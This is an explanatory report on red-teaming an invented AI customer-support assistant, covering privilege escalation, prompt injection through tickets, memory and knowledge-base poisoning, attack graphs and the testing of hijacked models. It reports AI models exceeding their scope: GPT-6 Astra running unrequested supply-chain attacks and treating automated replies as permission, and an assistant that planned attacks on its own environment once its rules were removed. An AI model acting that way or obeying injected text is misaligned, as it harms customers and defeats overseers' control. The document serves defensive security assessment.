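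All the details below are invented. The second starting position follows the advice in *From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch and Harang, 2025) to assume that an attacker may control the model behind an agent.

| Decision | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objectives | No customer's data reaches another customer or an outsider. No outsider gains administrator rights or changes another customer's record. No summary recommends new access rights merely because a ticket asks for them |
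| Attackers | An outsider who can file 100 tickets a day and reply to them. In separate tests, an attacker who already controls the model's tool calls |
| Components | The model as the assistant uses it, its instructions, the harness, the knowledge base and the process that adds articles to it, memory, all tools, the service account, the container and its network connections, the customer-records system, and the summaries as engineers see them |
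| Depth | Testers work on a copy of the system with fictitious customers. They may read the instructions, settings and logs, combine weaknesses, and send up to ten replies per ticket. They stop once they have read one fictitious record that should be out of reach or gained administrator rights |
| Time | Two testers from 2 to 20 November 2026, or 30 working days in total: 4 for fixed rules, 12 for writing and adapting attacks, 8 for running trials and reading results, and 6 for the report |
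| Trials | 60 for each of 24 wordings, plus 60 without hostile text for each objective, or 1,620 in all |
| Judging | Logs and database checks for the first two objectives. For summaries, a separate language model, with a person reading every reported success and a sample of the failures |

| Exclusion | Reason | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The model provider's servers, weights and training | They belong to another company | Whether the model has hidden faults or an intruder could alter it |
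| The chat supplier's servers | They belong to another company | Whether an outsider could read the chat by breaking into them |
| Direct contact with staff | The assessment concerns the assistant's influence on them | Whether an engineer would reveal a password by phone |
| Engineers' decisions | The company plans a separate exercise in January | How often an engineer would follow a hostile summary |
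| Malicious employees | They start with far more access and need their own assessment | What someone who can edit the knowledge base could do |
| Flooding the system with requests | Availability is not among the objectives | How many tickets would stop the assistant from working |

Devansh recommends 10 to 20 pages for a scope document and considers anything shorter incomplete. A complicated system may well need that many, but for the support assistant, the company can put the network addresses, software versions, test accounts and contact details in an attachment and keep the decisions on one page that the people approving the test will read.

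## What privilege escalation means for an AI agent

Under the support assistant's scope, no outsider may gain administrator rights, but an attacker might not need them because the assistant's service account can already read every customer's record. If a hostile ticket gets the assistant to open a record, every access check passes, yet the attacker has used a power that the company gave only to its own software. Privilege escalation means gaining the use of powers that were not granted. To apply that definition to an agent, testers have to decide whether to compare its actions with the account's permissions, what the task requires or what the company intended.

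### Escalation between accounts and programs

In vertical escalation, a user with few rights gains those of a more powerful account, as when an outsider becomes an administrator of a customer-records system. In horizontal escalation, a user reaches the resources of another user of the same rank, as when one customer reads another's record. AI models can now find ways to escalate privileges themselves. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how its model GPT-6 Astra combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to get from an unprivileged user to root, the account that controls a whole Unix or Linux machine.

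The standard precaution is least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Every user and program should have only the privileges its job requires. If the service account cannot delete customers, nobody can trick the assistant into using it to delete them.

Least privilege doesn't help when a program needs a permission but uses it for the wrong person. Norm Hardy named this problem the confused deputy in 1988. His example was a compiler that had permission to write files in a system directory. A user who had no right to change the billing file in that directory named it as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote it.

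Two programs can also pool their permissions. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Android phones. One app can read the user's email credentials and another can use the internet. If the first app passes the credentials to the second, the second can send them to a stranger, which neither app could do alone.

The support assistant could itself be a confused deputy. It can both read records and post to the chat, so it doesn't need to combine its permissions with another agent's.

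### Actions that the request did not need

Ji and colleagues compare an agent's actions with the user's request. Their formal model contains users, agents, tools and databases. An agent receives user queries, tool results and text retrieved from databases, and can respond by calling a tool or messaging another agent. Each action includes its details, so opening Alice's record and opening Bob's are different actions. A round starts with a query and ends when no agent makes further calls.

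For each query *q*, the model assumes a set *T_q* that contains the minimum actions needed to fulfil it. An action *τ* (the Greek letter tau) is a privilege escalation if it is not in that set:

*τ* ∉ *T_q*

When a customer reports a failing export, *T_q* might contain searching the knowledge base, looking up that customer's record, running the export script once and posting to the chat. Opening Bob's record is outside the set, so it counts as an escalation even though the service account has permission to do it.

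By going through every type of input and action in the model, the paper derives five ways to attack:

1. A malicious user puts hostile instructions in a query.
2. Hostile instructions arrive in a tool's result.
3. They arrive in text from a database that the attacker has tampered with.
4. One agent sends another a message that makes it misuse its tools, which is the confused deputy problem again.
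5. An untrusted agent from a third party calls tools without authorisation.

The attacker may know the whole architecture but cannot change the model's weights or interfere with the running software. The last two attacks need several agents, so only the others apply to the support assistant.

### The smart-home attacks

The paper's main case is an agent that controls a front door. Guests can leave messages for the owner, but only the owner may open the door or grant someone access. A guest tries to get in by planting instructions and succeeds against three published defences.

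SecAlign trains the model to resist injected instructions, but the attack was still feasible when the prompt combined the owner's request to read recent messages with a guest's demand to open the door. IsolateGPT puts each tool in its own compartment and has a language model plan which tools to use. Hostile text that the agent retrieved in one step of a plan still reached a compartment that lacked proper permission checks, and the door opened.

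CaMeL fixes the order of tool calls before the agent reads any outside text, so a message cannot add a call. In one attack, the owner asked the agent to grant access to a daughter whose ID was in a recent message. The attacker had added text to that message claiming that the attacker's ID was hers. CaMeL made exactly the calls it had planned and gave the attacker access. Testers who check only which tools an agent used would miss this attack. It is an escalation under the minimal-set definition because the owner's request required granting access only to the daughter's ID.

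In another case, a user installs a third-party web-search agent. Before each search, hidden instructions make it ask the agent that controls the smart lock to open the front door. The search agent has no access to the lock, but the lock agent carries out the request. A search agent without hidden instructions can pass on the same request if it retrieves a malicious page.

### SEAGENT, a defence based on information flow

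SEAGENT, a defence from the same paper, records how information moves between agents, tools and databases during a round and blocks forbidden patterns. It does this without calculating *T_q*. Each tool has labels for properties such as its sensitivity and the trustworthiness of its output. One rule stops untrusted outside text from leading to the use of a moderately or highly sensitive tool that changes something or runs a program. Another stops sensitive personal data from flowing into the email tool.

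No attack succeeded against SEAGENT in its developers' tests on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. On AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces that NIST's researchers also used, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and 0.8% of the time against IsolateGPT. On InjecAgent, attacks through a poisoned database succeeded between 50% and 80% of the time against an unprotected agent, depending on the type of harm. The developers found no large benchmark for attacks between agents, so they tested those with a case study.

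SEAGENT's effect on accuracy in ordinary tasks was uneven. In one test, accuracy rose by about four percentage points when a task needed one tool but fell from 79% to 71% when it needed two. In a second test, with SEAGENT's memory component switched on, accuracy on two-tool tasks fell from 74% to 50%. Average accuracy in that test fell from 73% to 68%, a loss the paper calls modest. The paper also reports only two false alarms, both caused by a label that marked Wikipedia as untrusted.

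The zero success rates depend on correct labels and on rules that the authors wrote for the attacks they were about to test. The labels could be hard to choose for the support assistant, because every ticket is untrusted outside text. If the company labels the diagnostic scripts as moderately sensitive, the rule could block them for honest customers too, but a low label would let a hostile ticket trigger one. The rule about personal data covers only the email tool, so the company would have to write another for the staff chat.

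### Permitted steps that add up to harm

Chu's (2026) *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* covers 116 papers published between 2021 and April 2026. It sorts threats by the part of the agent they attack and lists privilege escalation under tool execution. Chu argues that harm from agents arises from "the composition of authorized actions" and that no single action need be harmful. This suggests defining privilege escalation as a sequence of calls that are each authorised but together exceed what was intended.

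Chu illustrates the problem with an invented customer-support agent. A user files a ticket about a missing refund and attaches a PDF. Tiny text in the PDF tells the agent to remember to silently approve this user's future refunds above $500. The agent saves this instruction to its memory along with a summary of the ticket, and replies normally. Six weeks later, when the user makes a new request, the agent retrieves the note and approves a fraudulent refund of $2,000. Both sessions look routine in the logs.

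The minimal-set definition covers one round at a time. Testers using it could flag the hostile note, because the agent did not need to save it to handle the ticket, but someone would have to read what the agent wrote to memory. Under the sequence definition, testers look at both sessions together. A single trial then has to include both tickets, because the attack can never work if testers reset the memory after each one.

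### Three cases in the support assistant

Suppose an honest customer reports a failing export, and the assistant opens that customer's record twice. The second lookup is unnecessary, but nobody gains anything from it.

In another case, a hostile ticket reports a fault in a data feed that the attacker's company shares with Bob's. The assistant needs both customers' records to diagnose the fault, so it looks them up and posts a summary in the chat. The ticket also asks for Bob's phone number "for reference", and the assistant includes it. The chat's readers include contractors who have no right to see customer records.

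In the last case, somebody has left an administrator's password in a settings file inside the container. A hostile ticket supplies a command, and the assistant runs a script that reads the file.

| Case | Account permissions exceeded | Minimal-set definition | Sequence definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded lookup | No | Escalation | No escalation |
| Lookup, then chat post | No | Escalation, because the diagnosis did not need the phone number | Escalation, if the company meant to keep customers' details from contractors |
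| Script reads a stored password | Not by reading the file, but yes if someone then uses the password | Escalation | Escalation, if the company did not intend scripts to read passwords |

A check of the account's permissions would not catch the leaked phone number, because the assistant is allowed to read Bob's record and post to the chat. Comparing tool names with the minimal set would not catch it either. The leak is visible only in the content of the post.

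How the formal model classifies the password read depends on where the command came from. If the ticket supplied it, the call falls outside *T_q*. If an approved diagnostic script reads the file whenever it runs, the call to that script is inside *T_q*, and the model does not describe what happens within a tool. Ji and colleagues assume that tools come from a trusted source. A company can't assume that about its own scripts, so testers should read the scripts and check the container for passwords.

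### Who decides what was necessary or intended

Ji and colleagues call the minimal set "oracle-defined", meaning that the model takes it as given, and acknowledge that it is often unknown in advance. There may also be more than one minimal set. If either a knowledge-base search or a diagnostic script would be enough to explain the failing export, each belongs to a different minimal set. An assistant that tries both has taken an unnecessary step whichever set is used, though most engineers would call it thorough.

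Under a strict reading, every inefficient step therefore counts as an escalation, and agents take many such steps. In the paper's test of honest tasks, 63% to 79% of the unprotected agent's tool calls and arguments matched the expected ones. Some of the mismatches would have been missing calls, which are not escalations. But others could count as escalations even with no attacker and no harm. If testers reported them all, the leaked phone number would be hard to notice among the repeated lookups.

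The definition can also miss an attack, because *T_q* includes whatever the request requires. In Include Security's example, Eve asked a chatbot to reset Bob's access token. Her request required that reset, so under a literal reading, this is not escalation. For the support assistant, the company should define the request as its own standing task, "diagnose the reported fault", and treat the ticket as material for that task. A demand for Bob's record is then outside *T_q* unless the diagnosis needs it.

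Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) told models to gain administrator control of part of a simulated company network. The models started with network access but no account in the company's systems. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, with safeguards disabled and no human defenders. This was vertical escalation in the conventional sense, but the steps needed to gain control were not escalations under the minimal-set definition, because the testers had asked for that control.

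The sequence definition avoids counting harmless detours, but someone has to establish what was intended. If nobody wrote it down, the testers and the company may argue about it after the test. Chu partly addresses this by ranking whose instructions should prevail in a conflict: the developer's, then those of the operator (the company running the agent), the user, and the environment, such as web pages and tool results. Under this ranking, text in a tool result can't override the company's rules, but the ranking doesn't help if the company never wrote a rule about contractors and phone numbers.

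AISI starts from a written boundary. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that AISI defines cheating in its tests as an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action taken to achieve the task's goal. As a supporting test, AISI has also considered whether the task required the action. In OpenAI's account of one incident, AISI judged a model's actions unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services outside the boundary and were not required for the task. Necessity is much easier to judge afterwards, with the complete log, than while the agent is running.

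Testers can do the same for the support assistant. They should report an escalation when the assistant gives someone data or control that the written rules deny them, or crosses a written limit on its own behaviour. They should list unneeded calls within those limits separately and use that list to identify permissions that could be removed, since an assistant that keeps opening records it doesn't need probably has access to too many.

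### Agents that exceed their task without an attacker

Ji and colleagues assume that agents escalate their privileges only when an attacker prompts them to. Their definition would also cover an agent that exceeded its task on its own, but they exclude that case from the threats they study. The assumption makes a defence easier to design, but recent evidence suggests that it is unsafe for some models and tasks.

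On 28 September 2026, AISI published an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in simulated security tests, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) summarises. AISI ran the model before its public release, with the filters that normally block such activity switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack (compromising software that other people rely on) against targets outside the test's scope, without being asked to. The rate was 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5.

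AISI then changed the instructions to limit the scope explicitly to a list of local systems, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed such attacks. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. So if the company's support assistant must ask before it runs an unusual script, a person has to answer, and the assistant has to treat silence or a stock reply as a refusal.

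The 29.2% comes from a security test, where attacking things is part of the job, so it does not estimate how often a support assistant would misbehave. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the model proposed the attack after a summary of earlier failed attempts, so the figure may describe what it does when the permitted methods have run out. AISI's main reservation is that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The result shows that an agent can cross a written boundary without any text from an attacker, at least with these safeguards off.

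OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take excessive access or circumvent controls in realistic browsing and workplace settings. The model's system card also rates it as better at staying within its authorised scope. Both sets of results could be right, because a model may respect limits better in office work and worse in a security exercise. The workplace tests are closer to the support assistant's job, but OpenAI ran them on its own product.

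The problem can also arise when agents do routine office work. *Emergent cyber behavior when AI agents become offensive threat actors*, from the security company Irregular, describes experiments in a fictional company where agents did jobs such as document research and maintaining backups. In some situations, the agents showed offensive cyber behaviour.

Testers can look for this by filing honest tickets that the assistant can't resolve by permitted means. For instance, the diagnostic script might fail because the assistant lacks access to a file. They then check the logs to see whether the assistant reports the obstacle or looks for a way around it, such as another account's password. Any violation belongs with the other harmful failures that involved no attacker. Similar behaviour during an assessment can also take the test beyond its authorised limits.

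### What operating-system security can supply

Operating systems have long had a similar problem, because they run programs for untrusted users. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) treats the language model as an untrusted user. It compares the harness to the kernel, the core of an operating system that controls access to everything else, and tools to the requests programs make to the kernel. On this view, the harness should check every tool call, whatever justification the model generates for it.

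The paper examines OpenClaw and three similar agents, which run on users' own machines and can install capabilities from third parties. All four put trusted and untrusted text into one shared context, whereas an operating system keeps the memory of different programs separate. All four also enforce file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming text, so an attacker who takes over that code may be able to disable those permission checks. Pirch and colleagues conclude that established techniques could mitigate many of these weaknesses, but that some capabilities remain insecure by design.

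Their analysis also explains why written guidance is a poor substitute for permissions. These agents keep their instructions and safety rules in text files, which influence the model but do not restrain it, and later text in the context can override them. A skill, which is a file describing how to do a type of job, doesn't fix the steps either. The model chooses tools as it works and may choose differently next time. A company therefore can't work out the minimum set of actions a request needs by reading the skill files.

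For the support assistant, the company can run the permission check under a different account and keep passwords out of the container. These controls, like the container's network rules, work whether a hostile ticket or the model itself caused the forbidden action.

But ordinary account permissions can't separate the assistant's customers from one another. An operating system usually distinguishes users by their accounts, while the assistant uses the same service account to access the customer-records system for every ticket. When the assistant opens Bob's record, that system can't distinguish work on Bob's ticket from work on Eve's, so horizontal escalation looks like normal use.

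The company can restore the distinction by giving the assistant, for each ticket, a temporary credential that opens only the record of the customer who filed it. Software outside the model must issue the credential based on the customer's login, because anyone could type another customer's name into a ticket. The shared data feed would need an exception, which an engineer could approve. Testers can then try to open Bob's record with Eve's credential, without using the model.

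Permissions of this kind don't limit what the assistant writes. With only its permission to post in chat, the assistant can post a summary that tells engineers to make Eve an administrator, so testers still need repeated trials to find out how often it does.

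## Mapping routes from a foothold to privileged control

Eve, who can only file tickets, may have several ways to become an administrator of the customer-records system. An engineer might give her the rights because of the assistant's summary, or the assistant might run a command that finds an administrator's password left in the container. An attack graph shows these routes on one diagram, making it easier to see which steps they share and which repair would close the most routes.

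### Attack graphs

Each node in an attack graph is a position that an attacker can hold, such as "has an employee's password" or "can run programs on the web server". Each edge, drawn as an arrow, is a step from one position to another. A route is a chain of edges from the foothold to privileged control. Some steps need two positions at once. For example, logging in to a database requires both its password and a network connection to it. If the graph doesn't show that both are required, it will contain routes that no attacker could take.

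Red teams used to draw attack graphs by hand. *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs* (Sheyner et al., 2002) called this tedious, error-prone and impractical beyond about a hundred nodes. It used a model checker instead, a program that explores the states a modelled system can reach. The user gives the program a rule, such as "the attacker never controls the database", and it looks for sequences of steps that break it.

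The number of states grows very quickly, so a network described by 20 true-or-false facts has 2²⁰ possible states, or about a million. Other tools, such as MulVAL, avoid this by giving each fact its own node. MulVAL applies a set of rules to the known facts and draws the resulting graph. For example, one rule might be that an attacker controls a database if they hold its password and can connect to it. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL to AI agents.

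BloodHound, from the security company SpecterOps, maps permissions in Active Directory, the directory of users, groups and machines on a Windows network. Suppose an ordinary employee belongs to a group that can reset a technician's password, and the technician can log in to a server that stores an administrator's credentials. Each permission may have a good reason, but together they give the employee a route to the administrator's account. Security Boulevard (2025) reported the release of version 8.0, whose OpenGraph feature extends this mapping to other systems.

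In July 2026, SpecterOps added Microsoft's AI agents to the commercial version of BloodHound. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) gives the example of a junior employee who may use an agent that logs in to other services with its maker's credentials. The agent can access the maker's cloud resources, which the employee can't. BloodHound records this as an "acts as" edge. It draws the edge only after confirming the relevant setting, and it omits several types of relationship that it can't yet verify, so a route may exist even where no edge appears.

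An "acts as" edge shows whose credentials the agent uses, but not whether the employee could get the agent to misuse them.

### Fixed and variable steps

For a system that contains an agent, testers should mark each step in a route as fixed or variable. A fixed step works every time under the current settings because it relies on a permission, a stored credential or an open network path. A variable step needs the model to comply or a person to act, so it may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next.

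One careful check is usually enough to show whether a fixed step works, but a variable step needs repeated trials. A company can remove a fixed step completely by deleting a permission, but it can usually only make a variable step happen less often.

Testers sometimes have to look closely to tell whether a step is fixed or variable. If a program automatically turns solved tickets into knowledge-base articles, a customer's text reaches the knowledge base by a fixed step. If an engineer reviews each article first, the step is variable, because it works only if the engineer misses the hostile text.

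### The support assistant's routes

The table below is a small attack graph in words. It assumes that the container can connect to the customer-records system and that articles enter the knowledge base automatically.

| Attacker's position | Next position | What the step needs | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can file tickets | Can run a command in the container | The assistant runs a command from the ticket | Variable (model) |
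| Can run a command in the container | Has the administrator's password | Programs in the container can read the settings file | Fixed (credential) |
| Has the password and can run a command in the container | Administers the customer-records system | The container can connect to the system, which accepts the password | Fixed (network path) |
| Can file tickets | Has a false recommendation in the staff chat | The assistant repeats a claim from the ticket | Variable (model) |
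| Has a false recommendation in the staff chat | Administers the customer-records system | An engineer grants the rights | Variable (person) |
| Can file tickets | Has text in the knowledge base | A program turns solved tickets into articles | Fixed (permission) |
| Has text in the knowledge base | Can run a command in the container | The assistant finds the article while handling a later ticket and runs a command from it | Variable (model) |

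Eve therefore has a password route, an approval route through the engineers, and a knowledge-base route that joins the password route at the container.

Suppose a planted ticket gets the assistant to run the command 5% of the time. Everything after that is fixed, so the whole password route also works 5% of the time. The chance that at least one of 100 tickets succeeds is:

1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%

The scope allows the outsider to file 100 tickets in a day. If the company rewrites the assistant's instructions and cuts the success rate to 1% per ticket, the chance that at least one of 100 tickets succeeds is still 63%. Filing about 510 tickets brings the chance back to 99.4%, so the new instructions delay the attack by about four days.

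Removing the password from the container closes the route, however often the assistant complies. The company should also change the password, because somebody may already have copied it. The attacker might still be able to run commands in the container, so the testers should check what else the attacker could reach from there.

The knowledge-base route uses the same password, so the same fix closes it too. Until then, it could be harder to notice than the password route, because the attacker has to file only one ticket. If the assistant finds the planted article while handling each of 50 later tickets and complies 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success is about 40%.

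The approval route doesn't use the password. The most effective wording of the invented report entry put the false recommendation in the summary in 18% of trials. If engineers granted administrator rights in more than about 28% of those cases, this route would work more often than the password route. Nobody has tested the engineers, but the company can close the route without waiting for that test by adding a fixed rule that makes the customer-records system refuse administrator rights to anyone who isn't an employee.

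In larger graphs, the best set of repairs is harder to see. In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing (2002) showed that finding the smallest set of security measures that makes a system safe is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem, which involves choosing the fewest items that include at least one from every group. Here each route is a group and its steps are the items. An exact answer can take too long to compute for a large graph, so they proposed a greedy method, which picks the measure that closes the most remaining routes at each stage.

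For the support assistant, removing the password closes two routes and the employees-only rule closes the third. Improving the model wouldn't close any of them, because the company can't reduce the model's compliance to zero. A simple count of shared steps would still favour improving the model, since every route needs it to comply at some point.

### Why multiplying success rates misleads

Suppose the company adds a second language model that reviews each command before the container runs it. In separate tests, the assistant forwards 20% of hostile commands and the reviewer approves 20% of them. Multiplying the rates suggests that 4% would get past both.

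That is right only if the two decisions are independent. The same false explanation may work on both models, so that the reviewer approves every command the assistant passes on. The route then works 20% of the time, as if the reviewer weren't there. If the reviewer blocks exactly the commands that the assistant passes on, the rate is zero. The separate tests are consistent with all of these results.

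The correct calculation is:

chance that both steps succeed = chance that the first succeeds × chance that the second succeeds after the first has

To use it, testers must measure the reviewer on commands that the assistant has forwarded. It is often simpler to run the whole route repeatedly and count how many attempts reach the end.

Multiplying the success rates of steps that aren't independent causes a larger error when the rates are low. If two steps each work 2% of the time, multiplying gives a 0.04% success rate for the route, or a 3.9% chance of at least one success over 100 tickets. If the second step always succeeds when the first does, the route works 2% of the time, and the chance over 100 tickets is 87%.

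To score an attack path, Gandhi and colleagues' tool looks up published success rates for attacks on each agent's underlying model and multiplies the scores along the path. Its database had 44 records, drawn from three papers and the team's own experiments. Multiplying the scores assumes that the attacks succeed or fail independently. That is especially doubtful in the two applications they tested, where every agent used GPT-4o-mini, because agents that share a model may well share its weaknesses. The scores might still help to sort a long list of paths for testing, but a company shouldn't read them as the chance of a break-in.

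Jha, Sheyner and Wing calculated an intruder's chance of success more carefully, by treating the graph as a Markov decision process. Their method repeatedly updates the chance of reaching the goal from each position, assuming that the intruder always takes the best available step. It requires each step's chance of success to depend only on the intruder's current position. But a ticket that has just fooled the assistant may be more likely than other tickets to fool the reviewer, so the graph would need separate positions for different kinds of ticket.

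Multiplying the steps' success rates can also overstate how many attempts an attacker needs when the attacker keeps a position after reaching it. If two independent steps each succeed 20% of the time, an attacker who must complete both with the same ticket needs 25 tickets on average. If success at the first step leaves a note in the assistant's memory, the attacker can then work on the second step alone and needs only about ten tickets in all.

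### Assuming that the model is already hijacked

The support assistant's scope includes a second attacker, who already controls the model's tool calls. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, recommends this kind of worst-case analysis, in which the model itself is "maximally malicious". The argument for testing this way has four premises:

1. The agent reads text that an attacker can influence.
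2. Nobody knows how to reliably prevent such text from taking control of a model.
3. Testers can't rule out a hijacking by failing to achieve one, because a better attack might succeed.
4. The damage a hijacked model can do depends mainly on its tools and permissions, which testers can check directly.

Testers should therefore begin with a model under the attacker's control and find out what it can reach.

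The second premise is well supported, because Nasr and colleagues defeated most of the 12 published defences they examined. Rescorla adds that the worst case includes a malicious model provider and an honest user whose vague instructions lead to harm.

Testers replace the model with a program that sends forged tool calls, so the results hardly vary between runs. In a day or two, they could find out which records the support assistant's service account can open, which files its container exposes and which addresses the container can contact.

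The main objection is that this approach ignores defences that work. In Anthropic's comparison, Claude Opus 5 resisted injections far better than GPT-5.6 Luna, but a test that assumes hijacking would give the same result for both. The result also wouldn't change if the company switched off a useful safeguard inside the model.

The resulting reports can also be inflated, because a hijacked model can do anything its tools allow. An owner who receives forty "critical" routes may take weeks to reach the one an outsider can use. *AgentLens* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how far possible and demonstrated routes can differ. Its tool found 70 candidate paths through five coding agents and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities by triggering them. The other paths might still work with a better attack, but nobody has shown this.

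Testers can meet this objection by reporting reach and likelihood separately. Reach is what the attacker gets if the model complies. Likelihood is how often the testers made it comply, and with how much effort. For the password route, the entry might read:

| Reach | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Administration of the customer-records system | 3 of 60 trials with the best wording, a range of about 2% to 14%, after 12 days of writing and adapting attacks |

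Presenting the findings this way gives a strong model credit for resisting attacks and still shows the owner what would happen if it failed. The company should usually prioritize routes by reach first, because likelihood depends partly on the testers' skill. If two routes have the same reach, it makes sense to start with the one that already works.

An assessment that assumes the model is hijacked can also miss some harm. Rescorla points out that limits on an agent's tools can prevent damaging actions but not a manipulated answer, such as an undeserved good review. The support assistant's false recommendation is such an answer, so the graph has to continue to the engineers who read it.

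### From a chat window to root

Published accounts of complete routes through a commercial agent are rare. In July 2026, a law firm published one on Mondaq about its own work, in which testers took over a consumer assistant through its ordinary chat interface.

According to the account, the assistant would run arbitrary commands in its own environment, so the testers had a foothold almost immediately. The assistant lacked administrative permissions and could not open an outside connection by the obvious method. It tried several alternative services until one worked, and the testers obtained a terminal with root access in the assistant's cloud container.

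The testers then found that the assistant's safety rules were in ordinary text files, which its own account could edit. They removed the rules and told the assistant to examine its surroundings. It installed scanning tools and wrote a plan for further attacks on its own environment. The testers also collected credentials and private keys, and had the assistant write an email designed to hijack a second agent that read it.

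The details in the article support a claim of root access inside one assistant's private container, which doesn't give an attacker control of the company's other servers or other customers' containers. This is narrower than the "full, persistent, root-level compromise" of the backend environment that the article describes. The assistant's plan might have led to that wider control, but the testers chose not to carry it out. On an attack graph, the later steps would be possible but untested edges.

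The article doesn't name the product or report how many attempts the testers needed. It also moves between "this case" and "one recent engagement", so the details may not all come from the same system. The firm updated its own version, *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (ZwillGen, 2026), on 28 August. That version no longer includes the account of root access and instead describes patterns across several assessments, without explaining the change. The case is therefore a useful example of how a route can develop, but weak evidence of how common such routes are.

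The assistant's search for another way out also shows a problem with drawing the whole graph in advance. The assistant tried the connection services itself, so the testers didn't have to know which ones would work. In some of its tests, ZwillGen now gives the agent an objective without prescribing the route, blocks some of the obvious steps, and watches whether the agent asks for help, stops or looks for a way around. For the support assistant, testers could block the usual diagnostic script and add any new steps they observe to the graph.

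### NVIDIA's four recurring failures

The chip company NVIDIA has a team that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes the team's assessments over six months, which ranged from simple coding tools to assistants that run continuously. When an agent proved exploitable, the testers usually found the same failures:

1. Too many people could use the agent. Some agents held one person's credentials but answered anyone on the internal network.
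2. The agent's tools allowed it to run arbitrary code. Even an agent without a command tool could sometimes do this by writing to a file that another program later ran.
3. Nothing limited the agent's outgoing network connections, so the testers could send data out or connect directly to the agent's environment.
4. Passwords and other secrets were stored in plain text where the agent could read them.

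Most of these failures create fixed steps in an attack route. An attacker still has to get the model to comply before using its tools, but NVIDIA's testers found that instructions to behave safely gave little protection. They often got agents to cooperate by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging the system.

Adding a second model to review commands didn't reliably help either. Coding agents routinely have to run tests and install software, so a reviewer tends to approve those commands. If an attacker controls the software being tested or installed, approving the command lets the attacker run any code they like. This is a practical reason to doubt that an assistant and its reviewer will fail independently.

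Some controls slowed the testers down. Agents that ignored unauthorised users were much harder to test. Where the network blocked outgoing connections, the testers had to do everything through the agent, which took longer and worked less reliably. They could still get some agents to reveal secrets in the chat, because blocking the network did not remove the agents' access to those secrets.

NVIDIA doesn't report how many agents the team assessed, how many it broke into or how often each attack worked, so the list can't show how widespread the failures are. It is still a good guide to which edges to check first. The support assistant's ticket form has to accept tickets from strangers, so the company can't fully apply the advice on access. But it can still remove the password, block unneeded connections from the container and replace general commands with a short list of diagnostic scripts.

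### Building the graph automatically

Several research teams published tools in 2026 that find possible steps or whole routes in an agent's software. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a program that checks an agent's code and settings against 57 rules. The rules mainly look for fixed steps, such as exposed credentials, overly broad access to files and missing isolation. The program doesn't run the agent, so it can't establish whether an attacker could use what it finds.

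Lv and colleagues add that missing check in AgentLens. The tool reads the agent's source code and draws a graph of its components and the calls and data that pass between them. It marks known or suspected weaknesses and any safeguards, then searches for paths from places where an attacker can supply text to operations that could do harm, such as running code or reading files. For each path, a language model writes a test conversation of up to five turns, and the tool runs it to check whether it causes a security violation. Experts reviewed the results by hand.

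Audits took an average of about 40 minutes per agent. Twelve of the 44 vulnerabilities have received CVE identifiers. The number of weaknesses in an agent is a poor predictor of the number of routes. Goose had 303 components with possible weaknesses and 12 candidate paths, while Aider had 60 such components and 19 paths. When the researchers compared tools on Aider, AgentLens found eight vulnerabilities that they could validate and Agent Audit found three. On Langflow, another application, AgentLens found 11 and Agent Audit found none.

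A separate test used 20 known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw. AgentLens found 15 of them with no false alarms, while the language model behind it found at most two alone. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how many unknown vulnerabilities AgentLens missed in the other agents. They also tested mainly coding agents, which may have different weaknesses from a support assistant.

The study doesn't report a success rate for each path. The team repeated test generation for Aider five times and found seven or eight vulnerabilities each time, which suggests the total is fairly stable. But a path that works once in 200 attempts and one that works every time would each count as one validated vulnerability.

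Results can also omit steps that depend on people. In one confirmed attack, hostile text in a project's documentation led Aider to request an internal network address. Aider asks the user to approve such requests, but neither the approval step nor the code behind it checks whether the address is internal. The test shows that the attack works if the user approves the request, but not how often real users would do so.

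A graph can also contain steps that don't exist. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026) describes a system that builds MulVAL graphs for AI programs that carry out penetration tests, but leaves measuring the accuracy of the security rules the system generates to future work. A wrong rule can produce a false route even if the program reasons correctly from it. Testers should therefore treat automatically generated steps as suggestions until somebody has checked them.

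It helps to attach the evidence to each edge. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) proposes a graph in which every claim links to its evidence. If a log turns out to be unreliable, the testers can follow the links backward to find every claim that depends on it. For the support assistant, the password edge would link to the settings file and the login record, and the model's step would link to the full set of trials.

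### Ranking routes and deciding where to stop

AgentLens uses this formula to decide which paths to test first:

priority = 0.7 × severity − 0.3 × length

Severity is the total score of all the weaknesses on a path, and length reflects the number of components involved. The tool divides each by the highest value among the candidate paths, then subtracts 0.3 times the length from 0.7 times the severity. For example, if a path of length 2 has one weakness scoring 9, and a path of length 4 has three weaknesses scoring 5 each, the shorter path gets 0.7 × 9/15 − 0.3 × 2/4 = 0.27 and the longer one gets 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40.

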